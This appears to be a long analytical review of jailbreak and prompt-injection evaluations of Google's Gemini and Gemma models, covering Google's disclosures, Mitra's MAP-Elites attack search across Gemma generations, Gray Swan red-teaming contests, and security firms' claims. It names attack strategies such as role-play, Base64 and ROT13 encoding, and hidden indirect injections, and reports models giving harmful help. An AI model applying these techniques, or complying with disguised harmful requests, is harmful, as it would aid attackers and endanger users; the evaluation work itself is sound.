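One outside evaluation came closer to testing safety behaviour. Evaluators sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, focusing on how malicious people might use the model. Google says the rate of overtly harmful responses was "low" but gives no figure, and it doesn't describe the prompts as jailbreaks.

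Google covers jailbreaks in a short passage called "Mitigation Assessment". Internal and external red teams continually test whether the safeguards withstand "universal and query-specific jailbreaks", and Google uses their feedback to improve the safeguards. A universal jailbreak usually means one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, and a query-specific one works on a particular request. Google published no success rates, attack methods or testing times.

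Google also says its cyber mitigations "substantially reduce the risk", again without giving a number. The mitigations it lists include fine-tuning and filters, so a single number for the whole set wouldn't show how much the training contributed.

Google's definition of a bad answer may be the most useful part for understanding jailbreak scores. An answer breaks the rules if it gives concrete help with an attack, but not if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. Gemini may therefore analyse a publicly known software flaw or discuss defensive coding. A stricter definition would produce a higher attack success rate (ASR) from the same answers, so a rate for Argon would be hard to compare with another company's unless both used similar definitions.

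Google used a demanding standard when it tested what Gemini 3 Pro could do. It gave the model up to 75 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. Applied to jailbreaks, that standard would be tough on the systems in the example above. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 75 attempts is

1 − 0.98⁷⁵ ≈ 0.78,

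or 78%. A system that stops 98% of attacks would usually count as broken.

### The case for judging the whole system

Users and attackers interact with Argon with its safeguards on. If someone asks for help making a pathogen, potential victims are equally safe whether the model refuses or a classifier deletes the answer. Google takes this view in its framework, judging the risk that remains after it applies its protections. It lists user verification, account moderation and bug bounties alongside safety training. When a model reaches a critical level, Google adds a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

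Testing a model without its filters also leaves out the consequences of getting caught. Google monitors for deliberate misuse and takes action against the accounts responsible. Suppose it closed an account after a filter had caught three answers. In system A, each attack that beats the model has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, so the chance that an attacker succeeds before the third catch is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the account stayed open, the attacker could keep trying until an attack worked. Real attackers can open new accounts and learn from their failures, so their chance of success would be higher than 14%.

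Filters are also easier to repair than models. When researchers report a new jailbreak, a developer can often update a classifier without having to retrain the model and check that it hasn't got worse at mathematics. Google includes "jailbreak detection and patching" among its possible safeguards. Over the course of a year, a system could therefore protect people well even if neither its model nor its filters recognised any new attack on the first day. But Google would have to notice each attack quickly, and one day might be enough for an attacker to get what they wanted.

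The main weakness of a system-level score is that it applies only to the system tested. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a guide for developers, describes some filters that customers can't change, others whose thresholds they can set, and the option of using Gemini itself as an additional filter. A startup's chatbot and Google's own app could run the same model and fail at different rates, so a system-level result needs to come with the settings used in the test.

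Google also has to protect Argon's weights. It warns in its framework that someone who obtained or altered a model's weights might be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model and those deployed around it.

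## Gemma's safety statements and an independent test across four generations

Outsiders can test Gemma without Google's filters, which they usually can't do with Gemini. Google DeepMind acknowledges in the first generation's technical report, *Gemma* (2024), that Gemma comes without "this layer of defense".

Downloaded weights also never change, so a researcher can run the same attack on a 2024 model and a 2026 model in the same week. The researcher doesn't risk losing an account for repeatedly requesting bomb instructions. Google doesn't see the attacks, so it can't train on them until someone publishes them.

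A result for Gemma is only a hint about Gemini, because Gemma is smaller and Google describes separate reinforcement learning recipes for it rather than the RL\*F it uses for Gemini. Google admits that it can't stop people from fine-tuning Gemma for malicious purposes, so someone with the weights may not need a jailbreak. Jailbreaks matter more for apps built on Gemma, where users can only type prompts.

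### Four reports, fewer and fewer numbers

The table summarises the safety training and safety results in the four technical reports. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Generation | Safety training described | Safety results | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (2024) | SFT, then RLHF | Wins 63.5% (7B) and 60.1% (2B) of safety comparisons with Mistral 7B; public toxicity and bias benchmarks | Relative; absolute |
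| Gemma 2 (2024) | SFT, then RLHF, then averaging several trained models | Wins 55% to 57.8% of safety comparisons with GPT-4o; same kinds of benchmark; violation rate "significantly lower" | Relative; absolute; verbal |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Imitation of a larger model, SFT and RLHF, with rewards that discourage harmful answers | Violation rate "significantly low" | Verbal |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | "Similar" to Gemma 3, plus a thinking mode | "Major improvements" and "minimal policy violations" | Verbal |

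The win rates come from people who compared two models' answers to the same prompt. For Gemma 1, Google used about 400 held-out prompts that tested "basic safety protocols". The 7-billion-parameter (7B) model won 51.5% of the comparisons and tied 23.9%, which gives a win rate of 63.5% when each tie counts as half a win.

A win rate depends heavily on the opponent. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind switched the opponent from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, and the same 7B Gemma's win rate was only 42.8%. A win also doesn't mean the answer was safe. If both models explain how to make a bomb, the one that adds a warning may well win.

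The public benchmarks mostly measure toxic language and stereotypes. On one of them, the average toxicity score was 8.04 for the older 7B model and 8.25 for the 9B Gemma 2, which is practically no change. These tests include no attempts to get around the model's refusals, so they show little about jailbreaks.

Google ran a more relevant test on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. It sent them a large number of "synthetic adversarial user queries", and people marked which answers broke policy. This test produces an absolute violation rate, but Google described the rate without publishing the figure. It called Gemma 2's rate "significantly lower", presumably than Gemma 1's. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) calls Gemma 3's rate "significantly low", without comparing it to anything.

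Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4 shows major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, with few unjustified refusals, but it gives no rates for either. Its model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, repeats these claims almost word for word. Google DeepMind also says that Gemma 4 undergoes the same safety evaluations as Gemini, which should include Google's assurance tests on held-out prompts.

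The list of policies has also changed. For Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, it included medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, as well as harmful disclosure of personal information. The Gemma 4 report lists neither, so even if Google had published violation rates for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, they might not have been comparable.

Google also ran fewer evaluations on Gemma 3, reasoning that thoroughly testing a more capable model often gives enough assurance about weaker ones. That reasoning works for dangerous knowledge, since a weaker model probably knows less about pathogens, but not for refusals, because a weaker model can easily be worse at refusing.

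### A search that keeps one attack of each kind

Subhadip Mitra of Rota Labs tested one model from each of the four Gemma generations. The first version of his paper was titled *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*. "Non-monotonic" means that safety didn't improve with every generation. Mitra revised the paper in November as *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) and changed several of its main claims.

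Most automated attackers search for the best attack overall. If role-play works, they may produce a hundred variations of it without testing whether anything else would work. Mitra used a quality-diversity algorithm, MAP-Elites, to search for the best attack of each kind. It sorts attacks into a grid and keeps the highest-scoring one in each cell.

The grid has three dimensions:

- Six strategies: role-play, encoding, impersonating an authority, hypothetical questions, conversations with several turns, and direct jailbreaks.
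- Six ways of writing the request: ordinary text, Base64, ROT13, leetspeak, pig latin and substituted Unicode characters.
- The kind of harm, taken from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests in seven categories.

Suppose the program has a role-play attack in ordinary text that asks for a phishing email. It might mutate the attack by rewriting it in leetspeak, which puts it in a different cell. The program stores the new attack there if the cell is empty, or replaces the existing attack if the new one scores higher. It can also cross two attacks, for example by combining the strategy of one with the request of another.

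Each run lasted 200 rounds of 50 attacks, or about 10,000 attempts. Mitra gives the grid 288 cells, enough for eight harm categories, but HarmBench has seven, so a full collection would hold 252 attacks. Each run therefore averaged about 40 attempts per usable cell, which isn't many for a patient attacker. Mitra ran the search three times on each model, starting from different random numbers.

The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of attacks in the final collection that work. An ASR of 33% means that the search found a working attack for about a third of the combinations it kept, not that a third of all attempts worked. The rate isn't directly comparable with Google's rates for Gemini.

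The search is adaptive, but it uses old methods such as role-play and Base64, which Google may well have trained Gemma 4 to resist.

### Where 68.7% and 33.9% come from

In the first version of the paper, Mitra reported attack success rates of 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4, each averaged over three runs. In the revised version, Mitra calls these figures non-refusal rates and gives much lower attack success rates of 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

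The difference comes from how Mitra counts a success. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each answer is a refusal, whether it's harmful and whether it's relevant. A refusal scores 0, and a harmful, relevant answer scores 1. Other answers score in between, such as 0.3 for a relevant but harmless one. The first version counted any score above 0 as a success, but the revised version requires the judge to label the answer harmful.

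Suppose someone asks Gemma for a phishing email in Pig Latin, and it replies by explaining what Pig Latin is. Gemma hasn't refused, but its reply doesn't help with phishing. The first version would still count this as a successful attack.

Gemma 4's rate is about half of Gemma 3's on the old measure and a third on the new one. The two versions are easy to mix up because Gemma 4's old figure, 33.9%, is almost the same as Gemma 3's new figure, 33.7%. Comparing those two figures would make Gemma 4 look no safer than Gemma 3.

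### Gemma 3 did worst

The table gives Mitra's revised results. All rows except the last two show attack success rates after the search, averaged over the runs. The last row is for the original HarmBench requests, sent once without a search.

| | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
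| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Harassment | 5.6% | 0% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| General harm | 26.4% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Illegal activity | 9.3% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 0% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| All categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Not refused | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Original requests, no search | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Gemma 3 has the highest overall ASR. Its three runs ranged from 32.9% to 35.2%, all higher than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But the runs on Gemma 2 ranged from 9.7% to 30.6%, so its highest ASR was only 2.3 points below Gemma 3's lowest.

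Three runs per model are too few for a convincing significance test. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three. If the two models were equally vulnerable, every result for one model would be higher than every result for the other in 2 of those 20, or 10% of the time, by chance. The usual threshold is 5%, so even a difference that clear wouldn't be significant. Mitra reported a significant result in the first version, but traced it to a programming error and withdrew it.

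I think the original requests are better evidence that Gemma 3 got worse, because there are 400 of them. The standard error of the difference between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 is roughly

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 400 + 0.113 × 0.887 / 400) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The actual difference is 6.1 points, more than three times as large. Chance in the choice of prompts is therefore an unlikely explanation, although a judge that misreads one model's style could still be at fault.

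This pattern is already clear in the results for the 400 original requests, which are themselves a static test, although Mitra writes that static benchmarks would miss it entirely. The search is more useful for showing how much worse the results get when the attacker can try again. Gemma 3's rate triples, from 11.3% to 33.7%.

Google and Mitra both report that Gemma 4 does much better than Gemma 3. They agree less about the earlier models. Google described Gemma 2's violation rate as significantly lower, while Mitra found hardly any difference between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2. They used different prompts and definitions of harm, so both could be right.

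### Misinformation and the judge

Gemma 4's results vary widely by category. Attacks almost never got harmful help with cybercrime, and none succeeded in three other categories. But the search found working attacks for more than half of the misinformation cells, and about 95% of the successful attacks on Gemma 4 were in misinformation or copyright.

What Google trains for may partly explain this. None of the five content policies in the Gemma 4 report mentions misinformation, which the report lists elsewhere as a risk on which Google offers developers guidance. A persuasive article full of false claims could count as a success for Mitra without breaking any of the five policies, so "minimal policy violations" and 52.8% can both be accurate.

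If Google left misinformation out of Gemma 4's safety training, the result would suggest that refusals trained on some topics don't carry over well to a new one. But Google may have decided that Gemma should write such articles, since novelists and teachers have good reasons to ask for them. In that case, the model is behaving as Google intended.

The judge is also least reliable in these categories. Mitra had a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, check 52 answers. The small judge had labeled 46 of them harmful, and the larger model gave 34 of those (74%) the same label. The labels matched for 18 of 21 answers in cybercrime, but for only 6 of 9 in misinformation and 5 of 10 in copyright. Gemma 4's true ASR could therefore be well below 12.3%.

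The two judges' agreement on harm was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This low value overstates their disagreement, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all the examples have the same label, as they did here. The bigger problem is that Mitra chose answers with high scores, so the check, like Google's manual review of flagged answers, is little help in finding harm that the judge missed.

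### Replaying old attacks

Mitra also replayed the attacks collected against each generation, unchanged, on the other three. With three collections per model, that made 36 replays. Harmful successes were rare, at 1.4% to 7.9% across all pairs of generations.

| Model attacked | New search | Replayed attacks, harmful answer | Replayed attacks, not refused | Original requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
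| Gemma 1 | 21.3% | 4.7–7.9% | 49–52% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% | 4.5–6.7% | 44–46% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% | 1.4–2.8% | 14–18% | 4.6% |

Attacks collected against Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time when replayed on Gemma 4, but a new search against Gemma 4 reached a success rate of 12.3%, about five times as high. A replay tests only whether old prompts still work, so on its own it would badly underestimate what an attacker who can search for new ones could do.

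Replay rates also depend on which attacks are collected. Mitra replays every attack, including those that never worked on the original model. Only about 34% of the attacks collected against Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 3. If all the successes on Gemma 4 came from that group, about 7% of the working attacks carried over (2.4 divided by 33.7), which is still low but about three times the published 2.4%.

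The last column of the table shows a surprising result: replayed attacks succeeded less often on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 than the original, undisguised requests. A disguise that gets a harmful answer from one model may lead another to misread the request and give a harmless answer. The mix of topics also differs, since the grid gives each category equal space and HarmBench doesn't. Still, a replay doesn't seem like a demanding test when direct requests succeed more often.

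### The claim that Gemma 4's defences generalize

In the first version, Mitra concluded that Gemma 4's safety gains "generalize" beyond the attacks found against earlier generations, because replayed attacks appeared to succeed 14% to 18% of the time on Gemma 4, compared with 44% to 46% on Gemma 3. Those rates turned out to include every response that wasn't a refusal, whether or not it was harmful. The rates for harmful answers alone are 1.4% to 2.8% on Gemma 4 and 4.5% to 6.7% on Gemma 3.

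Gemma 4 still does better, but the results for Gemma 1 undermine the argument. Google finished Gemma 1 in 2024, so its training can't have prepared it for attacks that Mitra's program evolved against Gemma 4. Even so, those attacks mostly fail on Gemma 1, which is otherwise easier to jailbreak than Gemma 4. Attacks tuned to one model tend to fail on another, whether or not it has good defences. Mitra now accepts that low transfer between all the generations makes this "weaker evidence" of generalization.

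Gemma 4's refusal rates are more promising. It refused 82% to 86% of the replayed attacks, while Gemma 3 refused about 55%. Gemma 4 evidently rejects many kinds of disguised requests, including ones the search never tuned against it. But Mitra didn't test harmless requests in the same disguises, so Gemma 4 may simply refuse most things written in Base64.

Google hasn't published a list of the attack strategies in Gemma 4's safety training, so an outsider can't be sure that any of Mitra's six strategies was new to the model. But as long as people keep copies of the weights, researchers can test Gemma 4 on methods invented after its release in April 2026.

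### Why reinforcement learning can't take the credit

All four generations went through both SFT and reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't by itself explain why one did better than another. The details of the training may have mattered a lot. But Google DeepMind calls Gemma 4's post-training similar to Gemma 3's, and those two generations differ the most in ASR.

The models also differ in many other ways. The Gemma 4 model Mitra tested has 31 billion parameters, and the Gemma 3 model has 12 billion. Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 can process images, while the first two generations handle only text. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) states that Gemma 4 isn't a modified version of any earlier model, so the differences go back to pre-training.

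Mitra suspects that adding image support disrupted Gemma 3's safety training. Gemma 4 also handles images and has the lowest ASR, so image support can't fully explain the result. Mitra also suggests that the training data or the reinforcement learning recipe changed, or that the search has more ways to attack a more capable model. For example, a model that can read ROT13 can follow harmful instructions written in it. But this ability can't fully explain Gemma 3's result either, because Gemma 3 also did worst on the original requests, which need no decoding.

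Some of these explanations would be easy to test, because Mitra's entire study took about 60 hours of computing on two graphics cards and the code is public. Gemma 4 comes in a 12B version, so Mitra could compare it with the 12B Gemma 3 and remove most of the difference in size. The two would still differ in architecture, because the 12B Gemma 4 processes images without a separate encoder. Comparing the 27B Gemma 3 with the 31B Gemma 4 would avoid that problem, but those models differ slightly in size.

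Testing reinforcement learning itself would require an ablation study, which outsiders can run on Gemma because Google releases the pre-trained weights. They could leave role-play out of all the safety training, then run Mitra's search with role-play alone. The result would show whether reinforcement learning can help against an unfamiliar attack, though Google's own reinforcement learning might work better or worse.

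## Outside attacks on Gemini compared with Google's claims

Outsiders can download Gemma but not Gemini, so they have to attack Gemini through Google's services. Google pays a few groups to do this and summarises their findings. Other groups choose their own attacks and publish the results themselves, which makes them a better check on Google's claims.

### The testers Google pays

The Gemini 2.5 technical report describes the External Safety Testing Program, in which independent groups look for weaknesses in Google's most capable models. By June 2025, the groups had tested Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, but none of the Flash models.

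For 2.5 Pro, Google gave the groups "black-box" access for several weeks, so they could send prompts and read answers but couldn't see inside the model. They worked in AI Studio, where they could turn the safety filters down or off. This is a strength of the testing, though Google doesn't say which setting each group used.

The outside groups tested an early version, Preview 05-06, because Google wanted findings while developers could still act on them. The groups never saw the final model, so the published findings describe a version that Google later replaced. No outside group checked whether the changes fixed that version's weaknesses or added new ones.

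Each outside group designed its own tests and wrote its own report. Some attacked by hand, while others built automated tests and gave Google quantitative results. Google's specialists then reviewed the prompts and answers and rated the severity of each finding. They know Google's policies better than an outside chemist does, but this meant Google was judging evidence of its own model's flaws. Google's public summary of the findings contains no success rates for the attacks.

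The lack of published figures is most obvious for indirect prompt injection. Outside testers looked for weaknesses in Gemini's function calls and for subject areas where attackers hijacked the model more often. It's hard to find those areas without measuring hijack rates, so the rates presumably exist, but none were published. Even one would help show whether the outside results were similar to Google's, in which the best trigger succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 63.8% of conversations.

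Most of the other findings are about what Gemini can do. In one exercise, experts in biology, chemistry and logistics played malicious actors, used Gemini to plan a mission, and had the plan graded for feasibility. Gemini gave detailed and often accurate information, but its steps were too broad to help an attacker much. It may have withheld more specific steps or been unable to produce them.

The group that studied radicalisation and threats to democracy came closer to testing safety training by measuring whether Gemini recognised harmful requests and how far it complied with them. Google had no internal tests of quite the same harms, so this group's compliance rate would have been especially useful.

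In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test its models, including Gemini 3.

The Argon report gives more room to outside testing. Its contents list includes a general section called "Independent External Safety Testing", plus about a page each on such testing for CBRN threats, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, all in chapters on dangerous capabilities. The chapter on misuse safeguards, which covers jailbreaks, has no such heading. External red teams did attack those safeguards, and their results may appear under the chapter's other headings.

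Help Net Security reported on 1 October 2026 that Google was also adjusting Argon's guardrails in response to early testers and taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Neither had led to a published jailbreak rate by then.

### Two thousand attackers

The largest public test that included Google's models ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on the Gray Swan Arena, a website where people compete to break AI systems. Google DeepMind helped sponsor it, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

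*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models from eight developers. The models played assistants with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. For example, a model might handle medical records while the attacker tried to get another patient's file. The attackers didn't know which model they faced, but they saw at once whether an attack had worked and could try again. An AI judge scored the attempts, and human experts decided appeals.

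About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The published attack success rate (ASR) is higher because it is measured per session instead of per attempt. The table shows the ASR, averaged over the models, for direct attacks by a user and for indirect attacks hidden in data the assistant reads.

| Attacker's goal | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Leak confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopt a harmful objective | 7.0% | – |
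| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones, so Google was sensible to train Gemini 2.5 against indirect attacks. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant overall, but the attackers succeeded against every model on every type of behaviour they targeted.

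Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't in the competition, but the organisers included it when they later tested 19 models on 4,700 of the successful attacks. They called this collection the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which is unrelated to Google's automated red teaming, also abbreviated ART. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attempt per behaviour, and most were close to 100% with ten attempts.

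Repetition alone would produce a jump of about this size. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 99.4%. The attacker can work through a list of attempts without needing a new idea between them.

According to the paper, the attacks "generalize effectively" to Gemini 2.5 Pro, although nobody had selected them for success on that model. Mitra's replayed attacks did much worse on other Gemma generations, but unlike Mitra, the competition's organisers replayed only attacks that had already succeeded.

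The paper's description of its setup doesn't mention Google's safety filters. This omission matters more for failed attacks, which either the model or the filters might have stopped, than for successful ones, which got past the model and any filters that were on.

### "Our most secure model family to date"

In May 2025, shortly after the competition, Google DeepMind called Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date" in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a post about indirect prompt injection. The claim compares Gemini 2.5 only with Google's earlier models, so Claude's better results don't contradict it, and neither would failing on nearly every behaviour when an attacker gets ten tries.

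The competition paper compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, with the other Gemini models tested, which don't, and finds no improvement in robustness. This is close to evidence that 2.5 Pro was no harder to break than its predecessors, which would contradict Google's claim.

Google measured large improvements using its three automated attacks on an email agent. Gray Swan used attacks that people had invented, in 44 different settings. If both results are right, Gemini 2.5's training may have protected it against the attack methods it trained on but done little against attacks that other people invented, which would be a failure of safety generalization.

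But the benchmark could hide a real improvement. Suppose the chance of success per attempt fell from 50% on an older Gemini to 30% on 2.5 Pro. Over ten independent attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would fall only from 99.9% to 97.2%, which would be hard to see on a chart. The benchmark also includes direct attacks, which Google's prompt injection training wasn't meant to stop.

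The competition gives good reason to doubt that Google's measured gains fully apply to attacks from outside Google, but it doesn't refute the claim that Gemini 2.5 was an improvement. A fair test would compare the single-attempt rates of Gemini 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 on the indirect attacks alone.

The same paper gives success rates for an attack template into which an attacker can insert almost any harmful task. In a single message, it worked on 58% of behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% with 2.0 Flash and 45% with 1.5 Pro. The rate was 33% with both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Google's models did worst of the five, but the paper uses this attack as an illustration, and it may be one that suits Gemini. All three Gemini models came before the adversarial training, so these figures describe the problem Google was trying to fix.

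### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan's second large contest covered only indirect prompt injection. Dziemian reports 464 attackers and more than 272,000 attacks, an average of roughly 21,000 for each of the 13 models they broke.

Attackers in the contest had to hijack the agent without the user noticing. In Google's email test, an attack succeeds if the passport number reaches the attacker, even if Gemini then tells the user that it emailed the number to a stranger. The contest's stricter standard should produce a lower success rate, but each success is more worrying, because a victim who doesn't notice the attack won't know to change a password or call the bank.

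Google sponsored the first contest but isn't among the organisations behind the paper on the second. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) work at Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American government institutes. Developers whose staff help run such a contest probably learn more from it, though Google's absence doesn't affect whether Gemini was a target.

The contest came too early to confirm or contradict the 0.7% figure for Argon, but it makes any claim of near-immunity hard to believe until people have attacked Argon a similar number of times.

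### "Improved" resistance in Gemini 3

Google's claims about Gemini 3 are harder to test than its claims about 2.5 because Google gives no success rates. In the November 2025 model card, Google DeepMind described the model's resistance to jailbreaks as "improved", and a month later it called Gemini 3 its "most intelligent and secure model to date". VentureBeat notes that the launch materials also describe stronger resistance to prompt injection without quantifying it.

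*ADVERSA* (2026) directly tests the next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a small scale. An attacking model held five conversations of up to ten rounds with each of three targets, and three AI judges scored the answers. The attacker jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro in one of its five conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in one and Claude Opus 4.6 in two.

Five conversations are far too few to rank the models. With one success in five, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The test was also easier for Gemini than for the other two models, because the attacking model refused to write three of its attacks on Gemini. *ADVERSA* attributes Gemini's measured resistance partly to these refusals. Similar refusals could also weaken Google's automated red teaming.

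The single successful attack on Gemini is more informative than the success rate. It worked in the first message by presenting a harmful request as academic research, and the same approach worked on Claude. Posing as a researcher is one of the most familiar disguises, and Google has very likely trained against it. This failure is therefore better evidence that protection against old attacks can be unreliable than it is evidence about new ones.

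Persistence hardly helped the attacker. Three of the four successes came in the first round, and the fourth, against GPT-5.2, came in the second after the attacker reframed its request. In the other 11 conversations, the attacker used all ten rounds and failed. A skilled person would probably have done better.

### Hours instead of minutes

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the institute's first public analysis of trends in the advanced models it has tested across the industry since November 2023. The institute's staff found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

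The testers could still break every system they tested, but they found that doing so was getting harder. Computer Weekly reports that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. An increase from ten minutes to five hours, for example, would be thirtyfold.

That is the best available example of how "improved" and "easy to break" can both be true. An improvement on this scale would deter people who give up after a few tries. An extra afternoon's work is not much of an obstacle to someone planning a biological attack over several months. Someone who only copies a jailbreak from a website avoids even that work, because the person who found the jailbreak has already done it.

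The finding describes the industry as a whole, so it neither confirms nor refutes Google's claim about Gemini 3. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that protection varies between companies, so Gemini could be well above or below the trend. The times reflect filters as well as training.

### A model that passed one test and failed another

Ranking models by their published attack success rates can be very misleading. Two tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from a Chinese competitor, illustrate the problem.

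*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (October 2026) reports that the share of unsafe answers across all the systems rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, an average resilience gap of 7.57 points. Three models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B, had negative gaps, which means they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than on plain requests.

The other test came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area. One public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked unchanged.

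Jailbreaks appeared to make DeepSeek's model safer in one test, but the model offered almost no resistance in the other. The benchmark averages over a fixed set of attacks, including many that may only confuse the model, while a real attacker needs only one that works. The two tests also covered different harms. Gemma 4's negative gap is reassuring about the attacks in the benchmark, but DeepSeek's result shows that it can't be taken as evidence of resistance to other attacks.

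The choice of judge can affect the measured attack success rate (ASR) more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the same kinds of answers in different ways. Attacks in languages with little training data had an average ASR of 96.0% when the scoring program only looked for certain keywords, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were harmful. Many of the extra successes were presumably confused but harmless replies, like those that inflated Mitra's first figures.

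The number of attempts had a similar effect. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts for each. In another experiment, they sent each request 100 times unchanged. Every request got at least one answer that counted as a success under keyword matching, and half did under the stricter judge.

The reusable attack from the 2025 competition succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50% of behaviours, and the attacker in *ADVERSA* succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 20% of conversations. These rates can't be compared to measure Google's progress, because the two tests had different attackers, goals, judges and numbers of attempts, and nobody ran either one on both models.

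Comparisons within one test are much more reliable, because the conditions are the same for every model. They can still mislead if one developer has trained on the test's attacks and its competitor hasn't. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the Gray Swan Arena, gives a similar reason for running live contests, which is that static benchmarks can create "a false sense of security" because their attacks don't adapt.

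### Claims from two security companies

Aim Intelligence, a South Korean AI security start-up, says it bypassed Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards in an internal test. According to the company, the model explained how to make biological weapons and homemade explosives. It also produced a slide deck making fun of itself, titled "Excused Stupid Gemini 3".

The company hasn't published a technical paper, its data or a log of the prompts, and the public account traces back to a single report in the Korean media. It's therefore unclear how many attempts the test took, whether the filters were on and who judged the answers. The company has good reason not to publish instructions for a biological weapon, but without details of the answers or an expert's assessment of them, "explained how to make" could mean anything from an encyclopaedia-level summary to a usable protocol.

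If Aim Intelligence's claim is entirely true, Gemini 3 Pro has at least one serious weakness. Google had more or less conceded this in the model card when it called jailbreaks an open research problem. The attack wouldn't contradict Google's claim of improvement, because Aim Intelligence reported no comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evidence that the same attack had failed on the older model, or taken ten times as long, would count against that claim.

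Another security company, Enkrypt AI, makes broader claims about Gemini 2.5 in *A multimodal red team study on Gemini Models*, a web page advertising a report. The page calls images and audio the "weakest spots", describes the success rates of image attacks as "alarming" and says that requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons got past the content filters. It doesn't give the success rates, the attack budget, how success was judged or any figures for competing models.

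Both companies are in a business that benefits when AI models look dangerous. Their claims may still be true, and Enkrypt AI's point about images fits Google's own assurance evaluations and fixed tests, where images were also a weakness for Gemini 2.5.

Google calls the overall violation rates in its assurance evaluations "low", while Enkrypt AI calls its own attack success rates "alarming". Both could be right, because Google's figure covers a broad set of test prompts and a security company looks for the attacks that work best. Neither company has published the rates needed to settle the disagreement.

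Outsiders who find a working attack can also report it to Google privately. Google (2025) says it works with outside researchers through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program and holds hacking events called BugSWAT. Private reporting is probably the best way to protect users, because Google can fix a weakness before criminals hear about it. But a privately reported attack doesn't add to the public evidence unless Google or the researcher later publishes it.

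## Reviews of how much Google discloses

Some critics of Gemini study Google's documents instead of prompting the model. They ask what the company published, when, and how much of it an outsider could check.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview in late March 2025, without a model card. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) described this in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* as an apparent breach of promises Google made at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The White House promise is the most relevant to jailbreaks, because Google agreed that its reports on major new models should include "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model’s fitness for deployment".

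A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson didn't say whether the British or American government institutes had also tested it.

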